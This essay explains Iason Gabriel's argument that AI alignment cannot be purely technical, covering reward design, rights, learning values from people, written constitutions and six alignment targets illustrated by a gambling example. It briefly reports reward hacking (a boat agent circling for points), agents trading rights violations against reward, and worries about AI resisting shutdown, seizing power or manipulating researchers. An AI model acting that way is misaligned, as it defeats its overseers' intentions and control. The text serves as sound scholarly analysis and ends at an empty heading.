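# Iason Gabriel's argument that AI alignment cannot be purely technical

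## The alignment problem and what Gabriel claimed about it

AI alignment is the work of making an artificial intelligence system act in accordance with chosen human goals, preferences or values. Much of the research concerns how to train a system so that it reliably does what its designers want. Iason Gabriel, a political philosopher at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory in London, argued in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020) that researchers cannot fully separate this question from the question of whose values, and which principles, the system should follow. People often shorten his argument to the slogan that alignment cannot be purely technical, which is close to what he wrote but not the same.

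### How an AI system gets its goals

Gabriel wrote mainly with reinforcement learning in mind, a family of training methods. In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent tries out actions in an environment and receives a number, its reward, for how well it is doing. It adjusts its behaviour to collect as much reward as it can over the long run. The designer states a goal by writing a reward function, the rule that sets how much reward each outcome earns. The agent then pursues what the function rewards, even if that differs from what the designer intended. Gabriel retells a case in which researchers trained an agent to maximise its score in CoastRunners, a boat-racing computer game. The agent piled up points by steering in circles and never finished the race.

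In inverse reinforcement learning, the system observes behaviour, such as a human expert moving a robot arm, and infers the reward function that would make this behaviour the best choice. An agent can then train on the inferred function, so the designer does not have to write one. The method is appealing because people can often show what they want when they cannot write it down.

Today's language models learn from human judgements in a related way. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2017) describes a method for tasks where people can recognise good behaviour but cannot specify it. People compared short video clips of an agent and picked the better one, and a program fitted a reward function to their choices while the agent trained on that function. For language models, people compare written answers instead of clips, and developers call the method reinforcement learning from human feedback.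 Many developers now also write principles in ordinary language for how the model should behave, and a model uses them to grade or revise answers. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, calls its version constitutional AI.

### Two parts of the problem, and two levels of ambition

Gabriel divides alignment into a technical problem and a normative one. The technical problem is how to get a system to act reliably on the values someone has chosen for it. It includes failures like the circling boat and the difficulty of supervising systems far more capable than their supervisors. The normative problem is which values or principles a system ought to act on.

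*Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects* (2025) classifies human ratings and written principles as solutions to the technical part of the problem. This seems right, although both can look like answers to the normative part because they supply values. Ratings supply values implicitly, through many separate judgements, and a constitution of written principles lists them explicitly. A company could use either method with values picked by experts or by the public, so neither method determines who should pick them.

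Within the normative part, Gabriel separates a minimalist from a maximalist aim. The minimalist aim is to tie AI to "some plausible schema of human value" and avoid unsafe outcomes, so even this modest aim involves values. The maximalist aim is for AI to follow the correct or best scheme of values, for a whole society or for the world. A medical assistant that never gives dangerous advice might meet the minimalist aim. To meet the maximalist aim, it would also have to give patients the right say in their own treatment and treat rich and poor patients justly. Gabriel thinks minimalists are right that a system which optimises for almost any single measure could harm people. He adds that we may have to go further in the end, because a system could be safe and reliable and still fall far short of what is best.

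Other writers divide the problem differently. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) adds two problems to the normative one: finding out what people actually want and what an action will lead to, and coping with a target that changes over time. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) makes a sharper objection, that the technical and normative parts both concern a system's objectives, so the division hides the institutions on which success also depends. Gabriel had faced a version of this objection in *Iason Gabriel on Foundational Philosophical Questions in AI Alignment* (2020), a podcast interview from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from advanced technology. The host, Lucas Perry, asked why he had not treated politics and governance as a separate part of the problem. Gabriel replied that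 political institutions would have to fit the kind of AI in question, and that nobody yet knew which kind that would be. His division is rough, but it is precise enough for asking whether one part can be left until the other is solved.

### Different names for the goal

Researchers had been describing the goal of alignment in different ways for decades before Gabriel wrote. An early version came from the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in living things and machines. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) worried that a machine may act too fast for its owner to step in before it does damage. He imagined a bottle factory programmed for maximum output, whose owner goes bankrupt on unsaleable bottles before learning that he should have stopped production six months earlier. Anyone who uses such a machine,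 Wiener wrote, had better be sure that its purpose is the one "which we really desire".

The Asilomar AI Principles, which came out of a 2017 conference in California, set a different target, under which designers should assure that the goals and behaviour of highly autonomous systems "align with human values throughout their operation". According to the Future of Life Institute, at least 90 per cent of the participants supported each of the 23 principles on the final list. That agreement is impressive, though a phrase as broad as "human values" is easy to agree on. The goal was narrower again a year later, when Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) asked in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* how to create agents that behave "in accordance with the user's intentions".

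Suppose a man who has sworn off gambling tells his AI assistant to bet the rent money. An assistant that follows his intentions places the bet. One that follows what he really desires may well hold back, and one that follows human values has to consider the family who live in the flat. For most requests, these three goals lead to much the same action. Gabriel argues that a designer has to know which goal the system should follow when they conflict, and he distinguishes six candidates, ranging from literal instructions to values.

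The vocabulary has not settled since. McKinlay, De Vos and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment*, reviewed 172 papers from a literature search that ran to November 2023. They found that authors used "values", "goals" and "preferences" interchangeably for the target of alignment. Authors commonly distinguished technical from normative problems by then, but work on the normative side was rarer and mostly conceptual. The research surveyed in *Structuring the Space of Sociotechnical Alignment* (2026) still focuses mainly on technical aspects and safety constraints, and often leaves its normative concepts unspecified. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) denies that the phrase "value alignment" has an agreed meaning.

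### Gabriel's paper and the simple thesis

Gabriel came to these questions from political theory. He took a doctorate in the subject at Oxford, held a fellowship at St John's College and spent some years working for the United Nations in countries emerging from conflict. Baird's (2026) Guardian profile, *'There's this deep mystery of what, actually, is this thing?'*, recounts that he was 33 when a friend told him to apply for a job at DeepMind. That was in 2017, when people who worried about AI fell roughly into two camps. The Next Web's *Meet the philosopher inside Google DeepMind* describes them as "AI safety", whose members feared a future superintelligence outside human control, and "AI ethics", whose members cared about present harms such as biased facial recognition. Gabriel tried to bridge the two in his paper. He told the Future of Life Institute in an interview that he also wanted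 machine-learning researchers to see that their work raised interesting questions about values, and moral and political philosophers to see that AI was worth their time.

The paper appeared online in January 2020, and the journal Minds and Machines published it on 1 October that year. It defends three propositions:

1. The normative and technical aspects of alignment are interrelated, which gives people on each side a reason to work with the other.
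2. It matters to be clear about the goal. Instructions, intentions, preferences, interests and values are different things to align with, and Gabriel thinks that an approach based on principles, which combines them in a systematic way, has considerable advantages.
3. The central challenge for theorists is to find fair principles, ones that people can endorse on reflection although their moral beliefs vary widely. It is not to find the true moral principles. Gabriel explores three ways of looking for fair ones.

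In his first proposition, Gabriel opposes what he calls the simple thesis, the view that researchers can solve the technical part of alignment in such a way that people can "load" whatever values they like later. He notes that the thesis sometimes tacitly implies that the search for answers to the philosophical questions can be put off. These are separate claims, because someone could believe that any values can be loaded later and still want to start arguing about values today, if only because the argument is likely to take a long time.

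Gabriel names nobody who holds the simple thesis. Among the works he cites, the paper by Leike and colleagues comes close to it. They proposed reward modelling, which learns a goal from a user's feedback and then trains an agent to achieve it. Because these steps are separate, it is natural to think that different feedback would change the goal without changing the rest of the system. They set aside the "preference payload", their term for questions such as whose preferences an agent should follow, how to trade off different users' preferences, and when the agent should disobey. They claim their approach is "agnostic to the ethical paradigm" as long as someone can supply enough feedback.

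This is very nearly the claim about loading, but the claim about delay is missing. Leike and his 2018 co-authors left the payload questions outside the scope of their paper but granted their "obvious importance", and Leike (2019) gave those questions their own page in the slides for his talk *Scalable agent alignment*. Most of the 2018 authors worked at DeepMind, and Leike's name comes first among the colleagues there whom Gabriel thanks for their help. The simple thesis is better read as a tempting assumption than as a position anyone firmly held. Gabriel's reasons for doubting it concern which moral theories suit reinforcement learning, and the choices about values that arise again when a system learns from examples.

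### What the slogan adds

Gabriel comes closest to saying that alignment cannot be purely technical in his own summary of the paper, *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment*, which DeepMind put on its website on 13 January 2020. He writes that the task of selecting appropriate values "is not one that can be settled by ...", which is a claim about the choice of values, not about alignment as a whole. In the paper itself he concludes that the techniques and the values "are not fully independent of one another", and that there is therefore "no way to 'bracket out' normative questions altogether". These claims connect techniques and values without ranking one above the other.

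Given Gabriel's definitions, the claim that alignment cannot be purely technical is close to trivial. He counts the choice of values as one of the two parts of alignment, so if that choice is not a technical matter, alignment cannot be purely technical. A researcher who defines alignment as getting a system to do what its user intends could agree with him about how to choose values and still call alignment a technical problem, because they would disagree only about what the word "alignment" means. Gabriel's claim that the two parts are interrelated has more content, because it could turn out to be false if engineers build systems that take on any set of values equally well.

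Huxiu's *DeepMind伦理学家Iason Gabriel* (2026), an article on a Chinese business and technology site, goes beyond the paper by attributing to Gabriel the view that the core difficulty is who selects the values, not how to make machines carry them out. Gabriel does not compare the difficulty of the normative and technical parts of alignment. He says the central challenge is finding principles that people who disagree can accept as fair, but he contrasts this with finding the true moral theory, and both tasks belong to the normative part. When he calls alignment "political not metaphysical", a phrase he adapts from the American philosopher John Rawls, he means that people need to agree on fair principles for AI while they go on disagreeing about what morality ultimately is.

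Gabriel thinks it "entirely correct" that researchers devote substantial attention to closing the gap between what people tell a system to do and what they mean, and he does not treat this technical work as secondary or futile. *The Challenge of Value Alignment* (Gabriel and Ghazavi, 2021) describes a division of labour in which technical research shows more precisely what the problems are and what kind of answer would be useful, while philosophers and the public give direction about the goals.

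Gabriel was also less sure of the connection between the two parts than the slogan makes it sound. When Perry pressed him on how training methods favour some moral theories over others, he called his remarks "quite tentative thoughts". He said much of it was conjecture because nobody had really tried to build an agent that follows a full moral theory.

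## Can the choice of values wait until the technical work is done?

The claim that AI alignment cannot be purely technical can mean three things. The first is that somebody has to choose the values, because experiments and proofs cannot determine which ones to choose. The second is that the way engineers train a system limits which values they can load into it. The third, and strongest, is that engineers should not go ahead until people have settled the values. A researcher could accept the first claim but still believe that engineers can load any values equally well, in which case the choice could wait until the technical work is done.

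Gabriel says without qualification that somebody has to choose the values, since none of the technical methods he reviews "avoids the need for moral evaluation altogether". He is much more cautious about whether training limits which values people can load. He says such a limit "seems possible" in the body of the paper and "likely" in the conclusion, although the sections in between are mostly about other questions. He asks for a "combined research agenda" and never says that engineers should wait. He also keeps part of the simple thesis as a design goal. He thinks AI should be compatible with a wide range of values, but that designers may have to aim for this deliberately.

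### Why rewards fit rights badly

His doubt about loading starts from a similarity between reinforcement learning and one family of moral theories. Under consequentialist theories, people should maximise good outcomes, much as an agent maximises reward. Under the best known of these, act utilitarianism, an act is right if it creates the greatest happiness for the greatest number. Gabriel thinks engineers will probably find it easier to align an agent with a consequentialist theory than with other kinds. Under some other theories, people need only have enough of certain goods, so an agent has no reason to keep maximising beyond that point. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies risks from AI, have designed "quantilizers" that are closer to this idea of having enough, because they may be indifferent between the outcomes in a top tier.

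Rights are harder to fit in. A right, in Gabriel's sense, protects a person from certain treatment however much others would gain from it. Suppose a company uses an agent to find out what its customers want. Reading their private messages would earn the agent a reward of 10 but violate their right to privacy. Asking them would earn it 1. The agent could also buy market data that is as useful as the messages but has a 5 per cent chance of containing stolen private messages. The designer subtracts a penalty from the reward whenever the agent violates someone's privacy.

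| Expected reward | No penalty | Penalty of 8 | Penalty of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the messages | 10 | 2 | −10 |
| Buy the file | 10 | 9.6 | 9 |
| Ask the customers | 1 | 1 | 1 |

A penalty of 8 is too small, since reading the messages still earns 2, compared with 1 for asking. A penalty of 20 stops the agent from reading them, but it will still buy the file, because a 5 per cent chance of losing 20 is an average loss of only 1. If the designer raised the penalty to just above 180, the agent would leave that file alone but buy one with a 1 per cent risk. For any penalty P, the agent prefers the suspect route as long as the chance of a violation is below 9/P. The penalty therefore lets the agent weigh violating the right against what it would gain, whereas people who believe in rights wanted to forbid the act.

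An infinite penalty makes matters worse. D'Alessandro points out in *Deontology and safe artificial intelligence* (2024) that virtually every act has some chance of causing serious harm, so an agent that may run no risk at all cannot act. Allowing risks of up to, say, 1 per cent lets it act again. But any limit is arbitrary, and it gives no guidance when every option exceeds it. For example, an agent that must cause either a thousand deaths or human extinction should not treat the two as equally forbidden.

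This is a difficulty in moral theory that would arise even without machines. People who believe in a right to life still drive cars, despite the risk of killing someone. Reinforcement learning is therefore only partly responsible for the problem with rights, but it adds pressure to express the answer as an amount of reward. Engineers can resist that pressure by giving the agent a limit separate from its reward, a technique called constrained optimisation. With a 1 per cent limit, the agent would refuse the file even if the reward were 1,000. Gabriel calls this perhaps the most promising approach, but he notes that engineers have to specify the constraints fully in advance and that agents tend to satisfy them only approximately.

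### What a reward can express and what an agent can learn

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, gave a more direct reply in an online exchange with Tan Zhi-Xuan, a researcher in computational cognitive science who had argued that the alignment community draws on too narrow a range of philosophy. Shah said that designers can reward actions or whole courses of action, not only outcomes, and that such rewards can express any moral view, although many views do not fit them naturally. In the example, the designer could withhold the reward from any course of action that includes buying a suspect file, whatever the file contains, and the agent would then ask the customers.

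Zhi-Xuan agreed that rewards can express more or less anything, but doubted that agents would learn what the rewards expressed. Because an agent sees only some cases in training, Zhi-Xuan thought it was unlikely to learn a concept like promising in a way that carries over to new cases, unless engineers build in a bias towards rules with a logical structure. Engineers could instead define the rewards over logical formulas, but then they would no longer be using "reward" in its usual sense.

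Part of this dispute has a mathematical answer. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) proved that the standard kind of reward, which depends on the current situation and action but not on what happened earlier, cannot express some tasks. In one of their examples, an agent on a grid may move in any direction as long as it always moves the same way. A rule that lets drivers choose the left or right side of the road but requires them to stick to it has the same form. A standard reward that makes both habits equally good has to make left and right equally good on every stretch of road, so it makes swerving between them just as good.

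They also searched for suitable rewards in small artificial worlds, typically with four situations and three possible actions. For each setting they drew 200 random sets of acceptable behaviour. In nearly every setting, some of the sets fitted no standard reward, so the failures are not confined to contrived cases.

None of this refutes Shah, who was talking about rewards for whole courses of action. The limits hold for rewards defined over the same situations as the environment, as *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) makes explicit. If the designer adds a record of which side the agent chose first, a standard reward can enforce the rule of the road. But Abel and colleagues left out rewards that depend on the full history because the number of possible histories grows so fast with length that such rewards may not be a reasonable target for learning, which is close to Zhi-Xuan's worry.

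D'Alessandro is more hopeful about getting machines to follow rule-based ethics. Philosophers have developed formal logics of duty, and language models have shown promise at sorting acts into the categories these theories use. But he worries about what such machines would do. Many rule-based theories hold that avoiding harm matters far more than providing benefits. Every life contains some suffering, so a capable system that followed such a theory might conclude that people should not have children and that humanity should come to an end. D'Alessandro assumes for the sake of argument that engineers can load whatever principles they like, which is the main premise of the simple thesis, and he still finds the choice of principles dangerous.

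Gabriel claimed only that rights would probably be harder to load than consequentialist goals. The formal results give this claim some support, at least for standard rewards, but they don't support the idea that rights are impossible to load.

### Learning values from people

If principles are hard to turn into rewards, a designer might let the system learn them from people. Gabriel considers agents that imitate a moral expert or infer values from records of how large numbers of people behave. He also considers running many agents in a simulated society and keeping the ones that behave best. These methods spare the designer from writing principles down, but they still require a choice of values, because somebody has to decide who the expert is, whose records to use, and what makes one agent's behaviour better than another's. Gabriel asks, for instance, whether the data should include the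 behaviour of sociopaths.

He bases this on the distinction between facts and values. What people do, or even what they believe to be right, does not determine what they ought to do, because they could be mistaken. Suppose a system learns to choose tenants by studying landlords' decisions in a city where most landlords turn away immigrants. It may learn their practice perfectly, but more records from the same landlords would not establish whether it should copy them.

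That seems right, but it weakens the simple thesis less than one might expect, because it shows only that somebody has to choose, not when. The same learning algorithm could work equally well on the landlords' records or on a housing tribunal's rulings. Someone who believes in loading values later can accept everything Gabriel says here and hold that the values are loaded when the data is selected.

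### The case for choosing later

Shah also thinks that engineers may not need a theory of value. He expects people to give AI tasks of growing scope, from investing a sum of money without too much risk to running a whole company. The danger is that a very capable system will not follow common sense or stay within its task, and that it may choose plans that work against people, possibly to the point of extinction. To remove this danger, engineers need a general method for building systems that pursue a specific task "interpreted the way we meant it", an aim known as intent alignment. They do not need to define "the good". Markets, regulation and public pressure would determine what people use such systems for, as they do with other technologies, and Shah counts that as governance, not alignment.

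He expects this route to be safer because it tolerates more error. If a powerful system pursues a definition of the good as hard as it can, the definition has to be nearly perfect, but a system that carries out a limited task with common sense can be wrong about many things without causing a disaster.

In the comments on MichaelA's *[Article review] Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, some readers of Gabriel's paper made a related point about the order of work. One expected most of the problem to lie in specifying or finding values at all, and argued that until researchers know what form those values will take, it is hard to see which questions about combining them will matter. Another compared the work to buying a pizza cutter, which is a waste of money if the pizza never arrives.

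Gabriel would repeat that safe AI can still fall short of what is best, and Shah could agree. Shah does not deny that people will have to decide what AI is for, but he thinks that this decision is not part of alignment and that engineers can start without it.

Zhi-Xuan's answer is harder for Shah to meet. Common sense includes a sense of how to treat other people, which personal assistants, care robots and legal AI will need constantly. Building a system that follows common sense may therefore be about as hard as defining the good. In one of Shah's own examples, a user asks an AI to suggest good policies for rising student debt, but a policy can be good for borrowers and bad for taxpayers. Unless the user had one group in mind, the system has to ask whose interests matter or rely on some view of its own.

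Shah replied that children learn common sense without any theory of ethics, and that a good enough imitation of a human would have to learn it too. Language models have since strengthened his case. In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith observes that these systems learn what helpfulness and honesty mean from human writing, early in training. Fairly basic methods then produce good behaviour that carries over reasonably well to new situations.

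Carlsmith concludes that an AI's values do not have to be exactly right, as long as it follows instructions safely. He compares it to an image classifier, which can be reliable enough to use without matching human judgement on every picture. He cares most that the system refuses to do things like resist being shut down or seize power. He wants it to be something like "deontological" about such acts, rejecting the acts themselves rather than just weighing their long-term results. Gabriel thought reinforcement learning might be poorly suited to this kind of constraint. If training can only teach a system to treat seizing power as a penalty to weigh against other rewards, that is a problem for intent alignment too, not just for more ambitious kinds of alignment. Carlsmith also warns that a system with long-term goals may look for the nearest strategy that its constraints do not rule out.

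In his next essay, *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy*, Carlsmith denies that people must work out which beings matter morally, or what consciousness is, before they build advanced AI. They only need to take the next few steps well. But he thinks some ethical concepts cannot wait, and his main example is manipulation. A system might be able to work out which true facts will change a particular person's mind, and in what order to present them. People don't agree on when this becomes manipulation, and a very capable system will have to apply the concept to cases that its users cannot follow. Carlsmith considers this urgent because researchers will want such systems to help with the rest of alignment, and those systems will be able to manipulate the researchers. Although he shares much of Shah's outlook, his argument is the best reason to think that part of the choice has to come early.

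### Written values in current language models

Language models give the simple thesis its strongest support so far, because developers can edit the principles they have written down. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) sets out the values and behaviour that Anthropic intends for its Claude models. Anthropic uses the document directly in training, according to Azar's Bloomberg report *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution* (2026). Most of it relies on principles and reasoning, but it also contains hard constraints, such as a ban on helping with biological weapons. A developer can now state a prohibition in a sentence without working out a penalty for breaking it, but must still get the model to obey it through training.

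Models have also changed since 2020, when Gabriel pointed out that Kantian ethics requires an agent to understand what a reason is. That was well beyond most artificial agents then, but language models now discuss reasons at length, so this obstacle has largely gone.

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) is closer to intent alignment. It tells models to follow a chain of command that ranks instructions from OpenAI, from developers who build on its models and from users. *Our approach to the Model Spec* says that benefiting humanity is OpenAI's own goal, not one for the models to pursue autonomously. But someone still had to decide whose instructions outrank whose, and which harms a model should prevent whatever the user wants. OpenAI has already revised these decisions, and a later version moved some rules that had been outside the chain of command into it. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* notes that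 whoever holds the top level of the chain can therefore change those rules.

Changing the text is easy, but the model then has to be changed to match it. In the October 2025 version, OpenAI acknowledged that its released models did not yet fully reflect the document. Written principles also leave a lot for somebody else to decide. In *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025) measured how much. They took two public datasets, one from Anthropic and one from Peking University, in which people had compared pairs of chatbot answers. For each pair, they had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, judge which answer better fitted each of 21 principles, such as being helpful or rejecting cruelty.

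In 15 to 20 per cent of the pairs, at least two principles favoured different answers. The human raters had in effect chosen which principle to put first, and no principle came first every time. In Anthropic's data, they tended to put rejecting conspiracy theories, racism and cruelty ahead of helpfulness and free speech. This is unsurprising, because Anthropic had collected this part of its data to make models less harmful.

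The raters often chose against the principles even when the principles did not conflict. When at least one principle favoured an answer and none opposed it, they chose the other answer 28.9 per cent of the time in Anthropic's data. In the Peking data the figure was between 14 and 20 per cent, depending on whether they were judging safety, helpfulness or the answer as a whole. Buyl and colleagues call these choices arbitrary, which seems too strong, because the raters may have been following values outside the 21 principles the researchers picked, and GPT-4o may have misjudged some of the answers.

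Buyl and colleagues then checked whether models picked up the raters' priorities. They trained reward models on the raters' choices, then used those reward models to train language models. For each model, they measured the share of pairs of principles that it ranked in the opposite order to the raters. On Anthropic's data, that share was 14.3 per cent for a reward model based on Meta's Llama-3 8B. For the Llama language model, it was 69.0 per cent before this training and 71.2 per cent after. The reward model had learned the raters' priorities fairly well, but the language model picked up almost none of them. Llama-3 8B is very small by 2026 standards and larger models may do better, but the result is a reason not to assume that a model will adopt values just because somebody has supplied them.

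Research can still go ahead on placeholder values. A laboratory can test whether training makes a model follow a document by using a provisional one and replacing it later. It has less freedom to postpone the choice once the public is using the model. Whenever two principles conflict, a rater, a grading program or the model itself will favour one of them, whether or not anyone at the laboratory has thought about which should come first.

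## Choosing what an AI system should follow

Anyone who writes principles for an AI system has to decide what the system should follow. Gabriel compares six options: instructions, expressed intentions, revealed preferences, informed preferences, interests and values. He starts with what a user literally says and moves on each time he finds a failure that the next option might avoid. People often shorten his list to instructions, intentions, preferences and values. This merges two kinds of preference that can conflict, and it omits interests, the first option that does not depend on what the user wants.

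As a test case, suppose a man with a gambling problem tells his assistant to move £500 from the rent account to a betting site. He has not asked his partner, who owns half the money. The site pays back 95 per cent of stakes on average, so he can expect to lose £25 if he bets the money once. If he bets his whole balance ten times in a row, he can expect to have about £299 left.

### Instructions and intentions

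An assistant that follows instructions does literally what the user tells it to do. The user stays in charge, and anyone can check whether the assistant obeyed. But literal obedience ruined King Midas, who asked that everything he touched turn to gold. Similarly, if the gambler types £5,000 by mistake, the assistant moves that amount.

An assistant that follows expressed intentions does what the user means, which takes a good grasp of language and of how people live. It would ask about the extra zero and might also point out that the rent is due on Friday. Gabriel notes, following the philosopher Michael Bratman, that intentions are part of larger plans that people leave partly unfinished, and the gambler presumably plans to keep his flat. But if he says he still wants to go ahead, his intention is clear and the assistant moves the money.

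Gabriel objects that people can intend things that are irrational, misinformed or wrong, and understanding better what they mean does not help with that. A very fast system may also face choices that its user has formed no intention about.

### What behaviour reveals about preferences

An assistant could instead follow the user's revealed preferences, inferring what he wants from his behaviour and helping him get it. Data on behaviour is easy to collect, and the assistant can act when nobody has time to give an order. Websites that choose what to show people based on their past clicks already work roughly this way. The gambler has bet on most Fridays this year, so the assistant moves the £500, and next Friday it may do so without being asked.

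The same behaviour fits many different preferences, a problem Gabriel calls "degeneracy", using a term from the computer scientists Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell. The extreme case is a reward function that gives zero for everything. Every behaviour then earns the maximum reward, which is zero, so every behaviour is optimal. The gambler's record therefore fits the theory that he cares about nothing.

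A researcher can rule that theory out by hand, but a more difficult one remains. Suppose betting is worth 3 to the gambler, an evening at home is worth 1, and he always picks what is better for him. He will bet. He will also bet if betting is worth −3, home is worth −1, and he always picks what is worse for him. Reversing both the values and the way of choosing always produces the same acts, so a researcher cannot tell the two theories apart by collecting more data about his behaviour. Yet the assistant should help him bet if the first theory is true and keep him away from the site if the second is.

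Most people would dismiss the second theory because nobody picks the worse option every time. They would be relying on an assumption about how rational people are, which they did not get from the data. That assumption is especially doubtful for the gambler, who may choose sensibly in the supermarket and badly on Friday nights. Gabriel, citing a 2018 paper by Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann, warns that reliable inference from behaviour may be impossible without controversial assumptions of this sort. Behaviour also reveals little about what people prefer in situations they rarely face, such as emergencies.

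Gabriel sees no clear reason for an assistant to defer to people's preferences, even if it could read them perfectly. Some preferences harm the person who has them, as in addiction. Others are malicious, or concern things that are none of the person's business, such as a neighbour's sexuality. People also adapt their preferences to bad circumstances. The economist Amartya Sen observed that someone who has known mostly misfortune may be more easily reconciled to going without. For example, a woman who has only lived in damp flats may search only for damp flats, and an assistant that learned from her searches would show her only those.

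### Preferences with the mistakes removed

Informed preferences are what the user would want if he were rational and knew the facts. If the gambler bets because he thinks he wins on average, he would lose interest once he understood that the site keeps 5 per cent, so the assistant holds back. But if he thinks £25 is a fair price for an exciting evening, knowing the odds would not change what he wants. "Rational" here only means choosing effective ways to achieve one's goals. Gabriel points out, following David Hume, that a fully informed person can be rational in this sense and still want to hurt himself or others.

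Some philosophers, including Immanuel Kant and Derek Parfit, hold that reason can determine which ends are worth having, as well as how to achieve them. On this view, someone who gives up health and friends to count blades of grass is irrational, however efficiently he counts. Gabriel does not rely on this view because philosophers disagree too much about which ends reason requires.

Skorburg and Sinnott-Armstrong (2023), in *The alignment problem's problem*, think Gabriel dismisses idealised preferences too quickly. They propose asking what an idealised observer would prefer, and describe an empirical method for approximating the answer. Philosophers usually describe an ideal observer as impartial as well as informed, and impartiality could exclude the malicious preferences that Gabriel's version allows. But the result would be harder to call the gambler's own preference, and somebody would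 have to decide which qualities make an observer ideal. That brings the proposal close to the values that Gabriel ends up with.

### Interests and values

An assistant that follows the user's interest or well-being does what is objectively best for him. It refuses to move the gambler's rent money, because losing it would harm him whatever he wants. Gabriel sees much to like in this target. People disagree about what makes a life go well, but most accept that it includes things like health, shelter, education and friendship. Gabriel suggests that not acting against human interests should be a rough condition for the acceptable use of AI, alongside safety.

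However, something can be in a person's interest without his being entitled to it. Stealing is sometimes in the thief's interest, and punishing an innocent person to prevent a riot might serve a whole society's interests but would still be wrong. Suppose the man had no gambling problem, the site was running a promotion that paid back 105 per cent, and he could cover the rent if he lost. The transfer would then gain him £25 on average, but half the money would still belong to his partner.

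An assistant that follows values can take this into account. Gabriel defines such an assistant as one that does what it morally ought to do, "as defined by the individual or society". One principle he considers is John Stuart Mill's harm principle, which lets people act as they wish unless they harm someone else. Under this principle, the man may waste his own money but may not risk hers.

The table compares the original case with two variants, one in which the odds are good and one in which a man without a gambling problem bets his own spare money.

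| The assistant follows | Case as told | Good odds, half the money hers | His own spare money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Moves the money | Moves it | Moves it |
| Expressed intentions | Moves it, perhaps after a reminder | Moves it | Moves it |
| Revealed preferences | Moves it | Moves it | Moves it |
| Informed preferences | Probably holds back | Moves it | Moves it |
| Interests | Holds back | Moves it | Moves it |
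| Values (harm principle) | Holds back | Asks her first | Moves it |

All six targets give the same answer about the spare money. In the case as told, the answer changes between revealed and informed preferences, which are a single target in the four-part summary. When the odds are good, only an AI that follows values would protect the partner.

### Why values, and whose

Gabriel prefers values partly because they can include the other targets. Under a principle like Mill's, an assistant can still follow its user's intentions in nearly everything and stop only at certain limits. Principles can also deal with fairness and rights when an action affects several people, and can cover things that a user's preferences and interests may leave out, such as animal welfare or the intrinsic value of nature.

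But under Gabriel's definition, if the gambler sincerely believes that a man may do what he likes with the household's money, an assistant that follows the gambler's values moves the £500. Choosing values as the target therefore achieves little until somebody decides whose values count and which principles express them. Gabriel acknowledges both problems and wants a fair process to resolve them.

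Gabriel thinks engineers can choose what an AI system should follow without first knowing whether objective values exist, because the system could only follow some set of beliefs about value. If objective values exist, people's beliefs may track them. If they don't, shared moral beliefs still help people cooperate and live together, so it may be prudent for AI to follow them.

This is hard to reconcile with his warning that people's moral beliefs can be mistaken. In a community where nearly everyone believes that a husband should control the household's money, an assistant that follows the community's beliefs will give a husband his wife's half. Gabriel is right that AI has to follow beliefs about value, but that doesn't mean it should adopt the beliefs people hold now. He needs some way of testing them, so his argument depends heavily on the process for choosing principles.

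Other writers would have AI follow social norms. According to lecture notes from Stanford, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues proposed in 2024 that a system should meet the standards appropriate to its social role, as negotiated among the people with a stake in it. In the gambler's case, a bank clerk would check his identity and make the transfer, whereas a debt counsellor would try to talk him out of it. In *Alignment is social*, the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield (2025) argues that AI should adapt to a society's norms as they change, and that a static document such as a constitution cannot achieve this. Both proposals explain better than a list of preferences why the right action depends on the setting. But a husband's control of the money can be a norm too, so both need a way to tell good norms from bad ones.

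### From one user to four parties

The partner is missing from most of Gabriel's six definitions because in 2020 he mainly considered one person with one AI system. In a chapter of *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues, 2024), he and Geoff Keeling, a philosopher at Google, describe alignment as a relation among four parties: the AI system, the user, the developer and society. They call a system misaligned if it disproportionately favours one of them at the expense of another. For example, a developer may profit from an assistant that keeps people engaged or dependent without benefiting them. The gambler would be in this position if the betting site paid the assistant's developer a commission.

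Gabriel and Keeling count only some imbalances as misalignment. Strong privacy protection may deprive a developer of valuable data, and perhaps of a viable business, but they see no ethical failure in that. They do count cases where society gains at the user's expense, as when an assistant restricts people's freedom too far for the sake of national security. Otherwise, a developer could call an assistant aligned because it refused anything that carried the slightest risk to others.

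They also revised what it means for an assistant to be aligned with its user. It should benefit him when he asks for help and in the way he expects, which combines his interests with his intentions. An assistant that served only the gambler's interests might quietly move the rent money somewhere he could not reach it. Under the 2024 account, that would be a failure because he never asked for that kind of help. Making the transfer would not be aligned either, because it would not benefit him.

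A lot depends on what "disproportionately" means. Gabriel and Keeling think that intuition is often enough to spot a disproportionate benefit, but that in the end principles have to determine what each party can claim. They conclude that an aligned assistant is one that satisfies the moral claims of the relevant parties.

Claims differ from interests. Suppose, leaving aside the gambling problem and the rent, that the man would enjoy his evening as much as a gift of £40. The expected loss is £25, so the transfer comes out £15 ahead, and someone who only added up interests would approve it. The partner can still object that the money is hers, even though her share of the expected loss is only £12.50. Gabriel and Keeling treat rights this way, as protections that an assistant has to respect even when overriding them would better serve people's combined interests.

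*The Fair Treatment of Unequal Claims*, a talk that builds on Gabriel's 2020 paper, takes a more exact rule from the philosopher John Broome: fairness requires respecting claims in proportion to their strength. The talk argues for adding randomness to algorithmic decisions, which makes sense when people compete for something they cannot share. If two patients have equal claims to one appointment, tossing a coin respects both. This would not help with the rent account because, although the couple own equal shares, it would hardly be fair to toss a coin over whether he may bet her £250.

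### "Helpful, honest and harmless"

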